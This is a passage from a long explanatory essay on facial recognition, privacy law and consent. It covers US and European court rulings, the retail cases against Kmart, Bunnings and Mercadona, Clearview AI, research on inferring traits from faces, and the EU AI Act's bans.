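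The reasoning resembles Hartzog and Selinger's. Police had always been allowed to follow a suspect's car, but doing so for long was difficult and expensive, so people could assume it rarely happened. Phone records removed the expense. They also covered everyone's past movements, so officers no longer had to decide beforehand whom to follow.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned a robbery at a credit union in Virginia. Police had a warrant requiring Google to hand over data on phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google first supplied anonymous records for 19 users. Officers then examined two hours of movements for nine of them and obtained the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Google's records could locate a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes.

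The government argued that two hours was too short to reveal much, since one stop at a doctor's office does not show why somebody went. Justice Elena Kagan disagreed. Her opinion listed trips, much like those in the woman's week, that most people would consider private, including visits to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. She also noted that police could use such data to see who had attended a political rally. The area around the credit union included a church, and the two-hour records showed people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

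Kagan also rejected the idea that a short extract from a huge database is a small intrusion, because the police can choose exactly which hours to look at. The same argument could apply to an officer who picks out one face on one afternoon from a month of stored video.

Carpenter had already established that obtaining days of phone records was a search, and the issue in Chatrie was whether obtaining a few hours of records was one too, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The Court ruled 6–3 that it was (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the period was too brief to count as a search and stressed that the police had drawn their boundary around a public place. The majority left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

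Neither Carpenter nor Chatrie was about cameras, and in Carpenter the Court said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. In Chatrie, Kagan distinguished Knotts partly because the police in that case had tracked a car only on public roads, whereas a phone goes indoors with its owner. A street camera can't follow people indoors, so police could argue that Knotts still covers it. Their opponents could cite United States v. Jones (2012), in which five justices thought that long-term satellite tracking of a car was a search, although cars travel mainly on public roads. The comparison with Carpenter is strongest for a search through months of footage from a whole city and weakest for a live scan that keeps no record of passers-by.

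### The protester on the Moscow metro

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on facial recognition in the case of Nikolay Glukhin, who travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for taking part in peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of Glukhin on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week after his journey. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration.

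Glukhin said that the police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him through the metro's live cameras. He could not prove this because Russian law did not require officers to record their use of the technology. The government did not deny his claim outright or offer another explanation for how officers had found him so quickly, and the judges accepted his account.

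In Glukhin v. Russia (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It noted that he had protested peacefully, endangered nobody and committed only a minor offence. The Court found that using such intrusive technology against him was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law. It did not prohibit facial recognition, but said that police need detailed rules and strong safeguards, and that live use requires the strongest justification.

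The judgment is directly relevant to the woman at the rally. Glukhin had wanted people to see him, and his picture was on a public channel, but the Court still treated the identification as an interference with his private life. Deleting unmatched faces would not have helped him, because the police were looking for his face.

### Whether the cameras keep people away

The judges in Strasbourg also thought that identifying protesters in this way could discourage others from protesting, which lawyers call a chilling effect. *Facial recognition technology*, a 2019 paper from the European Union's fundamental rights agency (FRA), raised the same concern about public assemblies. The fear is plausible, but it is difficult to study whether people really stay away.

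The easiest method is to ask people what they expect to do. The Home Office, for example, surveyed people about avoiding areas where police are scanning. Experiments can go a little further. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, reminded some of her 255 participants that the American government might be monitoring them online, then asked how willing they would be to discuss air strikes on Facebook. Participants who saw the reminder and thought such monitoring justified were less willing to speak if they believed that others disagreed with them. The experiment still measured willingness rather than what participants later posted.

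Other researchers have looked at what people did after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined 32 months of traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views dropped abruptly after the revelations, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the revelations, and found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Both studies are good reasons to take chilling effects seriously, though reading or searching online in private is quite different from standing in a crowd.

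The most direct evidence on facial recognition and protest comes from China. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched local governments' purchases of the technology with records of unrest. Officials bought more of it after protests. To separate cause from effect, the economists used the weather, since people protest more in good conditions. Good weather increased unrest by less in places that had already bought more of the technology. This suggests that the cameras suppress protest, but it cannot show how much of the effect came from people staying at home out of fear and how much from police reaching organisers sooner. The evidence also comes from a state where protesters risk much more than they do in London.

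Amy Stevens, Pete Fussey, Daragh Murray and colleagues (2023) interviewed people in Zimbabwe, where activists and journalists described changing how they communicated and whom they trusted because they believed they were being watched. Such interviews show how fear of surveillance affects people who have strong reasons for it, but not how common the effect is.

Scanning may deter people more or less than they predict. Someone who tells a survey that they would avoid a scanned street may still use it to get to work, while someone who expects not to care may stay at home after a friend is arrested. The woman in the example needs her clinic appointment and will probably go even if there is a camera on the lamppost. The rally is easier to skip, and nobody will notice if she does. A convincing British study would have to compare attendance at similar protests with and without announced scanning,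 rather than ask the people who turned up.

### Strangers with face search engines and camera glasses

Private individuals can now also identify strangers. A face search engine takes a photograph and searches the public internet for other pictures of the same face, which may lead to a name. In 2024 two Harvard students used a face search engine with camera glasses and public records to identify people they passed. Collins (2026) recounts in *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me* that the students found names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses, and confirmed some of the details by talking to the people, who did not know how the students had recognised them.

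The students were demonstrating a risk, but the equipment has since become common. Meta's manufacturing partner reported selling more than seven million pairs of the company's smart glasses in 2025, according to Collins. Most owners presumably use them to take pictures and listen to music, and the glasses are sold without a function for naming strangers.

In February 2026, Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* described press reports of Name Tag, a feature Meta was developing that would let wearers identify people and ask its AI assistant about them. Meta planned to offer it first at a conference for blind people, who could use the glasses to find out who has come into a room. An internal memo said that privacy campaigners would be busy with other issues at the time.

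In June the magazine WIRED found large parts of the system in the app that accompanies the glasses. The app was on more than 50 million phones, but the system had never been switched on for the public. The software would compare each face with templates stored on the wearer's phone. It also cropped faces it did not recognise and stored them for later processing, whereas British police say they delete such faces.

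Meta removed the code a day later, and a vice-president, Andy Stone, described the feature as exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). The company had earlier said the software did not exist, according to Constantin's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026). The episode shows that a company can build most of such a feature before the public hears of it, but that publicity can still stop its release, at least for a time.

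Other makers are entering the market. In November, Komando (2026) reported in *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* that Samsung's camera glasses were due in December and that American senators were asking Meta whether it used images of strangers to train AI.

Much of the legal protection described above would not help the woman if another protester's glasses identified her at the rally. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private individuals, and Glukhin won his case against a state. A police operation at least has a published policy and an officer she could ask about it. A bystander has to rely mainly on a small light that shows when the glasses are recording. *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that the AI in Meta's glasses can use the camera to analyse what is in front of the wearer without turning on that light.

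## Whether anyone can consent to being scanned: signs, opt-in and shops

Shops that scan faces often put up a sign, but under European law, consent requires much more than walking in past it. Suppose a man who needs milk enters a supermarket past a notice about facial recognition, and a camera scans him at the door. The shop might argue that he agreed by coming in. He did at least have a warning, unlike someone who walks past a stranger in camera glasses.

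### What counts as consent in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. It forbids organisations to use biometric data to identify people unless one of ten exceptions applies. One exception is explicit consent, which a person must give freely, by a clear act, for a specific purpose and knowing what it involves. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

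To make an informed choice, people have to know who is collecting their data and why, and many signs don't tell them. One at the entrance to Kmart, an Australian discount chain, read: "This store has 24-hour CCTV coverage, which includes facial recognition technology." It gave no reason for the cameras. A fuller sign in larger letters would help customers who stop to read it, but not small children or people who don't know the language.

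Consent must also be specific. A shop that only wanted to recognise banned shoplifters could describe that purpose precisely. If it also wanted to count repeat visitors or share pictures with other businesses, it would have to ask shoppers to consent to each use separately.

Even with better wording on the sign, walking through the door is not a clear act of agreement, because the man would have done the same if he had never noticed the sign. Under the GDPR's preamble, silence and inactivity do not count as consent. For biometric data, consent must also be explicit, which normally means a signature, a ticked box or a spoken yes, and he has given none of these.

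A shopper does not choose freely if the only way to refuse a scan is to go home without milk. That is a serious hardship in a village with only one shop, though a small one in a town with five supermarkets. Under the GDPR, consent is also doubtful when a business makes a service depend on data it doesn't need, and a shop can sell milk without a face template. A pedestrian has even less choice about a police camera, because the police have power over the public.

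Shoppers have no practical way to withdraw consent to facial recognition. The system may delete a shopper's face template soon after he enters, leaving nothing to withdraw, but he can't opt out of being scanned on later visits. A shop could hardly offer that option, because the shoplifters on its watchlist would use it to avoid detection.

### Scanning without consent can still be lawful

The man has not consented, but the shop may not need him to. Consent is only one legal basis for using personal data, and organisations with watchlists rarely rely on it. British shops usually rely on their legitimate interest in preventing crime, together with a provision of British law on preventing and detecting unlawful acts. The British government plans a code for businesses. Police work against crime falls outside the GDPR, under separate data protection rules. In Britain and the European Union, these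 rules let police use biometric data without consent when this is strictly necessary for law enforcement.

On this view, the sign at the door gives notice rather than asking for permission. Operators generally have to tell people about the cameras whichever legal basis they use, so they can break the law by posting a vague sign or none at all, even where the scanning itself is lawful.

Someone who complains "I never agreed to this" is therefore usually right but may still lose the case. One advantage for the people scanned is that a shop without their consent has to show that scanning everyone is necessary and proportionate, and a regulator can check its reasons. If a sign were enough to create consent, the shop could point to it and leave customers to protect themselves.

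### The argument that consent is impossible

Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, argue that nobody can validly consent to facial surveillance, even when asked properly. They build on the legal scholar Nancy Kim, whose work on the limits of consent gives priority to individual and social autonomy.

The argument is that people can't consent to being scanned if they can't understand the risks. A supermarket shopper may understand that a camera will compare his face with pictures of shoplifters, but he can't know which databases his face template might later reach, who might buy the company that holds it, or what software will be able to infer from it in ten years. Selinger and Hartzog call such risks "impossibly opaque". Even if the shop could list them all, people make poor decisions when they have to weigh a remote danger against getting on with their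 shopping.

In their view, the law doesn't make up for this, because new uses appear faster than legislators can regulate them, so someone who agrees today can't count on protection against later uses.

Selinger and Hartzog think that even if individuals could give valid consent, it would still conflict with interests that people hold in common. If almost every customer in a town gladly signed up, each agreeing to give up only their own obscurity, cameras would become normal in its shops, and the few who objected would have nowhere to buy food unobserved.

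*Privacy Nicks* (2024), an article by Hartzog, Selinger and Johanna Gunawan, describes how this could happen gradually. Courts and regulators often look to social norms when they decide what violates privacy, but those norms shift as people get used to being observed. Doorbells, watches and glasses each take away a little privacy, and courts and regulators ignore each loss as trivial. Consent given after several years of this would partly reflect what people had learned to put up with.

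Hartzog and Selinger apply the argument to companies that offer a choice. In *Why You Can't Really Consent to Facebook's Facial Recognition* (2019), they gave Facebook some credit for not forcing the technology on its users, but considered the offer too flawed for anyone truly to consent. They are also sceptical that consent justifies unlocking a phone with a face, a use that EDRi does not oppose.

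The argument that unknown risks prevent valid consent may be too broad. Patients consent to operations whose long-term effects nobody fully knows, and courts do not treat their consent as void. The comparison is imperfect because a surgeon can describe an operation's known dangers, while the dangers of a stored template depend on what other people decide to do with it. Deleting templates promptly would remove many of those dangers, so the argument is more convincing for databases that keep templates than for gates that discard them.

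The argument about shared interests does not have this weakness. But it is an argument about harm to other people, and it would justify restrictions even if everyone understood the risks perfectly.

### Opt-in lanes and separate doors

Some uses of facial recognition come close to meeting the GDPR's conditions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, described one example in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. Registered passengers at an airport can choose to board by face, much as at EDRi's kiosk. The camera stands inside a separate gantry so that it captures only people who have agreed, and other passengers show their documents as usual.

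The board contrasted this with a hotel whose cameras alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have all agreed, but the system has to scan all the other guests to find them. The board considered the system unlawful unless those guests had consented too.

A supermarket looking for shoplifters has the hotel's problem in a worse form, because its watchlist is meant to find people who would never opt in. It could open a second door without a camera, but thieves would use that door. It could post a guard there to check identity cards, but customers who refused the scan would then have to queue and give their names, which is hardly a free choice either.

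Businesses have also resisted asking permission for less urgent purposes. In 2015, nine privacy groups walked out of US government talks on a voluntary code because industry representatives would not accept that companies should ask before identifying a stranger in the street. Hartzog and Selinger quote Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy lawyer who took part in the talks, as blaming financial interests for the industry's position. He said many companies hoped to target advertisements by age, gender and ethnicity, and that shops were using the technology to recognise VIPs, shoplifters and people known for bringing lawsuits.

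### Policing by consent

British police often say that they police by consent. The phrase comes from principles associated with Robert Peel, the home secretary who founded the Metropolitan Police in 1829. These principles hold that the power of the police depends on public approval. The Home Office explained in 2012 that this means the public's common consent, and that no individual can withdraw consent from the police or from a law.

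A police force can therefore scan someone who objects and still claim to be policing by consent, as long as the public broadly accepts the cameras. One person's agreement doesn't establish public approval either. The BBC's Sonja Jessup gave police her photograph and let them scan her face for a demonstration, but she could not consent for other passers-by.

The government's surveillance camera code, first issued in 2013, uses the phrase "surveillance by consent" and requires the community's consent to be informed. Operators must not assume they have it. It is hard to say how the public gives this kind of consent. North Tyneside and Preston councils enabled facial recognition without consulting residents, who therefore had no opportunity to give it.

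An Act of Parliament would be better evidence of consent than a police force's own policy, since elected members would have debated the limits and could later change them. It would also answer part of Selinger and Hartzog's argument, because if the harm falls on everyone, a body that represents everyone is better suited to judge it than a shopper deciding whether to go in. Legislators can't foresee every use either, but unlike shoppers, they can order inspections or make a law expire after five years.

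A majority may readily accept facial recognition if the burden falls mainly on other people, for instance if police set up their vans mostly in poorer districts. And if people become used to cameras, the politicians they elect will too. Hartzog argues that present American laws, and similar provisions in the European Union's AI Act, speed up the slide towards mass surveillance.

Collective consent has no obvious equivalent for shops, because customers do not elect a supermarket's management. Regulators and courts have had to decide which shops may scan customers without asking them.

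### Kmart and Bunnings in Australia

Australian law requires organisations to obtain consent before collecting biometric data, with some exceptions. One applies when an organisation has reason to suspect unlawful activity and reasonably believes it needs the data to take appropriate action. Carly Kind, who led the Ada Lovelace Institute when it called for a moratorium, is now Australia's privacy commissioner and has applied this test to two large retailers.

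Kmart used facial recognition in 28 shops between June 2020 and July 2022 to stop refund fraud, in which people claim refunds for goods they never bought. Cameras took five or six images of every customer at the entrance and again of anyone who went to the returns counter. If a customer asked for a refund without a receipt, staff could call up footage of that person arriving. For this to work, Kmart had to keep the face templates of everybody who had come in. It has not made public how long it kept them.

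In *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, Kind (2025) found no evidence that Kmart had asked for consent. Valid consent in Australia must be informed, voluntary, current and specific, and Kind did not accept that customers had implied their consent by walking past Kmart's sign.

Kmart relied on the exception for unlawful activity. Kind accepted that refund fraud was a real problem and that the manager responsible sincerely believed the system was necessary, but did not think the belief was reasonable. The system worked against only some kinds of refund fraud, and it saved very little compared with Kmart's annual revenue of 9.2 billion Australian dollars. Kmart could have moved the returns counter to the entrance, fitted goods with radio tags or insisted on proof of purchase. Kind had seen no evidence that the company assessed these alternatives before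 it installed the cameras. Kmart started requiring proof of purchase in August 2024, and told Kind that customers had become more aggressive as a result.

Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware chain, had a better case. Between 2018 and 2021 it used facial recognition in 62 shops to look for people it had listed as high-risk, including some who had attacked or threatened staff or been involved in organised theft. It deleted everyone else's data in an average of 4.17 milliseconds. Kind ruled in November 2024 that Bunnings had broken the law, partly because customers had not consented and the signs were unclear or missing.

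On 4 February 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the main part of that decision, finding that Bunnings was entitled to scan customers without their consent. According to *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings’ use of facial recognition technology*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the company could not have obtained consent from everyone who came in. The tribunal accepted that scanning was a serious intrusion. But Bunnings had a severe problem with repeat offenders, its shops are very large, and a violent customer can pick up an axe or a drill from the shelves. The tribunal also gave weight to the almost immediate deletion.

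Much of the disagreement between Kind and the tribunal was about how sure a retailer has to be that facial recognition will help. Kind focused on the system's limitations, such as customers who cover their faces. The tribunal found it enough that Bunnings could reasonably believe the cameras would help with repeat offenders, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* explains.

The tribunal ruled against Bunnings on other points. It agreed with Kind that a company collects a person's data even if it holds the data for only a few milliseconds. It also found that Bunnings' narrow entry notices and single poster had not properly told customers about the cameras, and that the company should have carried out a formal risk assessment. Kind did not appeal, but said in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision* that other retailers should treat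 the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light".

Bunnings has treated it as permission to expand. In December 2026 it announced that it would introduce facial recognition in South Australia from February 2027, in Victoria from mid-year and then in the other states and territories. The company recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive, intimidating or violent incidents in its Australian shops in 2025–26, according to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026). John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, replied that cameras help to investigate crimes but don't prevent them.

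Kmart has also asked the tribunal to review the decision against it, and hearings are due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. The Bunnings ruling should help Kmart argue that its belief was reasonable. But refund fraud is less serious than assault, and Kmart kept innocent customers' facial templates, while Bunnings deleted them.

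### Foodstuffs in New Zealand and Mercadona in Spain

New Zealand's Privacy Act starts from whether an organisation has a lawful purpose and needs the information for it, rather than from consent. The supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island tested facial recognition in 25 shops from February to September 2024, at the recommendation of the privacy commissioner, Michael Webster, who monitored the trial. The cameras made almost 226 million scans, many of them of the same customers on different visits, and raised 1,742 alerts, or about one for every 130,000 scans. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts as matches, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025).

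Webster found that the trial complied with the law. The intrusion was high because the cameras scanned every visitor, but safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. The system deleted 99.999 per cent of the faces within a minute. The finding covered only the trial, and Webster wanted further improvements before Foodstuffs North Island made the system permanent or extended it. Webster also concluded that the trial had reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violence, but urged some caution about the results. In August 2026 the company published its own assessment of the privacy risks, *FSNI FRT PIA* (2026), which makes the company and its shops fully responsible for using the technology lawfully. Bunnings had put facial recognition into all its New Zealand shops by July.

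New Zealand has since adopted special rules for biometric data, the Biometric Processing Privacy Code, which took effect on 3 November 2025 for new systems and on 3 August 2026 for those already running. Organisations must assess whether a system works and whether its benefits justify the intrusion, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *What is the Biometric Code* (2025). A shop doesn't need each customer's agreement. The code also allows organisations to run a limited trial before they have to show that collecting the data is necessary, because it may be hard to know whether a system works without trying it. During a trial, however, a shop scans thousands of people before it knows whether the system works.

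In 2020 the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona introduced a similar system, scanning everyone who entered about 40 of its shops to find people whom courts had banned from them. It said it deleted other customers' data within 0.3 seconds. Spain's data protection agency found in 2021 that none of the GDPR's exceptions covered the system. The agency held that a court order against one offender did not justify processing the biometric data of every customer, including children, and that Mercadona was protecting its own interests rather than a substantial public interest. The chain abandoned the system and paid a fine of 2.52 million euros, reduced from 3.15 million for prompt payment.

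Mercadona's watchlist was arguably fairer than the one at Bunnings, because judges, not shop managers, decided who should be banned. Mercadona also deleted data quickly. The results differed largely because the two countries allow different exceptions. An Australian retailer can rely on its own reasonable belief that scanning is necessary, while a Spanish retailer needs a law that recognises a substantial public interest and provides safeguards.

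### Written consent in Illinois

Illinois requires more explicit consent than any of these countries. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a private company must tell people in writing what biometric data it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release from each person. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. The act covers scans of face geometry and has no general exception for catching thieves. A shop with a live watchlist would need a signature from everyone who entered, so the act in effect bans live watchlists in most shops.

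People can enforce the act themselves by suing a company that violates their rights. They can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent, $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or their actual losses if those are higher. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that claimants do not have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself, in a case about a theme park that took a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass. The ruling matters for facial recognition because people scanned without permission can rarely show a financial loss.

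The court went further in 2023, ruling that each scan was a separate violation. A customer scanned once a week for a year could then have claimed at least $52,000. The state legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one award for repeated scans by the same method, which would reduce that customer's minimum claim to $1,000. It also confirmed that an electronic signature is enough to give consent.

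The lawsuits changed what large companies were prepared to do. Facebook paid 650 million dollars to settle a claim that it had made templates from users' photographs without permission. Later in 2021 it shut down the system and said it would delete the templates of more than a billion people, although it gave public concern and unclear regulation as its reasons. The act does not apply to state and local government, so it does not stop the Illinois police from scanning a street. It also would not satisfy Selinger and Hartzog, who doubt that a signature shows that someone understands the risks.

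### Clearview AI and faces from the internet

The Illinois act also applied to Clearview AI, an American firm that copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites to build a face search engine, and sold access to police forces and private companies. The people in its database had not walked past a sign warning them about scanning. Most have never heard of the company, and many did not post the pictures themselves.

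Clearview argued that it collected only images that were already public. Canada's privacy commissioners rejected this in 2021, finding that people who put pictures on social media had not agreed to let a company use them for identification. The same conclusion follows from Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. A woman who posts a wedding photograph expects her friends to see it, and may not mind if strangers do, but that does not mean she expects it to be used in a police search. The photograph may also show fifty guests, and she could not consent for them.

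According to Hartzog's *BIPA*, the company promised in May 2020 to end its dealings with private businesses. Two years later it settled an Illinois lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, accepting a permanent, nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. It also agreed not to sell to Illinois police for five years, but the settlement left police access in place elsewhere in the country.

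A separate group of claimants who objected to being in Clearview's database sought money, but the company could not afford to pay much. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave them a 23 per cent stake in the company's value. The stake was then estimated to be worth about 52 million dollars, and would be worth more if the business did well.

European regulators have fined Clearview repeatedly but have struggled to stop it. France, Italy and Greece each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024, but Clearview has no office in the European Union and disputes that the GDPR applies to it. The EU has since banned the untargeted scraping of faces to build facial recognition databases. In Britain, a tribunal cancelled a £7.5 million fine in 2023 because it found that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed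 that ruling in October 2025.

Residents of some American states, including Illinois, can ask Clearview to remove them from its search results. They first have to send the company a photograph of their face.

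## Sorting people: inferred traits and watchlists

Clearview's software identifies people by name, but a camera can also be used to sort people without naming them. An advertising screen in a shopping centre can show adverts based on estimates of each shopper's age and sex. People also object to watchlists as a form of sorting. A police force, a government department or a shop manager decides whose faces to look for before anyone switches on a camera. Better software can't correct a watchlist that includes the wrong person, although it may improve the estimates of age.

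### How a classifier chooses a label

Developers train a classifier on thousands of photographs that people have labelled, for instance as "male" or "female". The labellers have often never met the people pictured and go by appearance, so the software learns to reproduce their impressions. It turns each new face into a list of numbers, much as face-matching software does, and scores each of the developers' labels. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent and returns the most probable label.

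Software that classifies faces as female or male usually uses a formula called softmax to convert its scores for the two labels into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. Scores of 1.2 for female and 0.8 for male become about 60 and 40 per cent, which leaves nothing for "neither". A non-binary person therefore gets one of the two labels. Developers can make the system answer "unknown" when the higher probability is low, but that treats the person as a man or a woman in an unclear picture. The software may also give one label a very high probability when neither fits the person.

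Ethnicity raises the same problem with more labels. FairFace, a widely used collection of training photographs, sorts faces into seven groups, so a man with an Indian mother and a white father has to be labelled Indian, white or one of the other five. Emotion software typically chooses between happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise and a neutral face, so it has no label for a bored commuter. Age is easier because everyone has a true age that developers can check the guess against.

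### Guessing sexual orientation and other hidden traits

The best-known attempt to infer a hidden trait is Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski's *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation* (2018). The Stanford researchers collected 35,326 photographs of 14,776 white Americans from a dating website and labelled each person's orientation by the sex of the partners they were looking for. An existing face recognition network converted the photographs into numbers, and a simple statistical model learned which numbers were associated with each orientation.

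The model compared two people of the same sex, one gay and one straight, using one photograph of each. It correctly picked the gay person 81 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women. Human judges were right 61 per cent of the time for men and 54 per cent for women, while guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With five photographs of each person, the model's accuracy rose to 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women.

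Identifying gay people with a street camera would be harder than choosing which of two people is gay, because most passers-by are straight. Wang and Kosinski illustrated this with a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men their model ranked as most likely to be gay, only 47 were. A government that wanted to persecute gay men might use such a model despite the 53 errors, and the researchers presented their work as a warning about that danger.

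Wang and Kosinski thought the model had partly detected facial structure, which would fit a theory that hormones before birth influence both the face and sexual orientation. In *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* (2018), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell offered a simpler explanation based on how people present and photograph themselves. They surveyed 8,000 Americans about make-up, glasses, beards and similar habits. A rule based only on whether a woman wore eyeshadow could identify the lesbian in a pair of women 63 per cent of the time, and six more yes-or-no questions raised this to 70 per cent. They also suggested that straight men tend to photograph themselves from lower down, which makes the jaw look bigger.

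John Leuner tested both explanations in *A Replication Study* (2019), using 20,910 new dating photographs. A model given only heavily blurred faces still chose correctly for 63 per cent of pairs of men and 72 per cent of pairs of women, so colour and brightness carried much of the information. But changing a person's make-up, glasses or facial hair made little difference to his models' predictions, which counts against the simplest version of the grooming explanation. Dating photographs can't settle the question, because people choose them to attract a particular kind of partner.

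Kosinski later ran a better-controlled experiment on political views. With Poruz Khambatta and Wang, he photographed 591 people in a laboratory without make-up, with their hair pulled back and their faces expressionless. In their 2024 paper, the software's guesses still correlated with the participants' politics at 0.22 after allowing for age, gender and ethnicity, so grooming doesn't explain everything in that case. But a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the differences in people's politics (0.22² = 0.048), which is far too little to tell how an individual passing a camera votes.

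Researchers have since extended the method to other traits. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Marius Guenzel and colleagues used software to score the personalities of 96,000 business school graduates from their photographs, and found that the scores helped to predict pay and seniority. Employers may favour certain faces, so this doesn't prove that the software could infer personality. In a medical study the same year, Dennis Bontempi and colleagues used a system called FaceAge and found that cancer patients looked about five years older than they were, and that those who looked older tended to die sooner.

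Critics of trait inference often call it a revival of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. That description suits many commercial products, but the FaceAge result suggests that a photograph may contain real information about health. If a camera could detect that information accurately, people would have a different reason to object, because it would reveal something about passers-by that they had not told anyone.

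### Gender and emotion

In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes examined 58 papers on automatic gender recognition. About 95 per cent treated gender as binary, and 72 per cent treated it as fixed for life. Keyes argued that better data would not solve the problem, because a camera cannot see a person's gender. A third label for non-binary people would not help much either, since they have no common appearance for the software to learn.

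In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues tested commercial services on 2,450 Instagram pictures whose owners had stated their gender. The services labelled cisgender women and men correctly about 98 per cent of the time, but mislabelled transgender men as women up to 38 per cent of the time. They mislabelled every non-binary person because none of the services had a correct label to give.

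People also misjudge one another's gender by sight, but they can apologise, whereas someone mislabelled by a screen may never know. The effect of a mistake depends on how the label is used. If a shop only counts its customers by gender, a wrong label hardly affects the person who receives it. But in 2019 Berlin's public transport company marked the gender pay gap with a ticket machine that used a camera to identify women and sell them cheaper tickets. A transgender woman rejected by the machine would have had to justify herself in a busy station.

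Emotion recognition has the weaker scientific basis. The software may detect a scowl correctly, but it then has to infer anger from the scowl. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists, found that people in cities scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. A camera system that looked for scowls on a station platform would miss most angry passengers and flag some who were not angry.

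In 2024, WIRED reported on documents about a Network Rail trial at British railway stations, in which Amazon software estimated the age, sex and possible emotions of passengers at ticket barriers. According to the documents, the results might help to measure passenger satisfaction and increase advertising revenue. Microsoft had withdrawn emotion and gender labels from its own face analysis service in 2022.

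The British government's consultation on a new law covered "inferential technology", such as emotion detectors, as well as facial recognition. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) cited the growing use of this technology as one reason the law was urgent. According to the Home Office, the proposals that followed in November 2026 would require every technology the police use to be independently tested for bias by age, gender or race. An emotion detector that was equally unreliable for everyone could pass that test, so a law would also have to require tests of whether the software can do what its makers promise.

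### What European law forbids and what it allows

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban covers both selling and using such systems, and applies to companies as well as public authorities. It applies even without proof that the system works. CMS's *EU Commission issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary of the official guidance, gives the example of a system that merely claims to detect someone's race from their voice.

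An exception covers labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, including for law enforcement. A developer may therefore label a set of photographs by ethnicity to check that every group is represented, and police may sort lawfully held images by hair colour.

The Act's definition of biometric categorisation also leaves out features that are both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of filters that let online shoppers preview a product on their own faces. According to the guide, the ban also does not apply when a system categorises a whole group without looking at individuals. It is less clear whether the ban covers a camera that labels each face in a crowd but keeps only the totals.

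The ban does not list age or sex, so it doesn't cover the advertising screen in the shopping centre, even though the screen carries out biometric categorisation. The German guide uses such a screen as its example of the term. The GDPR's strict rule on biometric data may not apply either. In its 2020 guidelines on video devices, the European Data Protection Board concluded that the rule did not cover a shop's system for choosing adverts by age and gender, as long as the system created no templates to identify individual customers. The shop would still need a legal basis for using personal data, and the AI Act requires operators of such screens to tell people that the system is running.

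The Act's ban on inferring emotions is narrower still. It covers only software that uses biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, including in job interviews and admission tests, and it has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Act forbids a call centre to track anger in its employees' voices, but not in its customers' voices. Detecting physical states such as pain or a pilot's fatigue doesn't count as emotion recognition, and neither does analysing written text.

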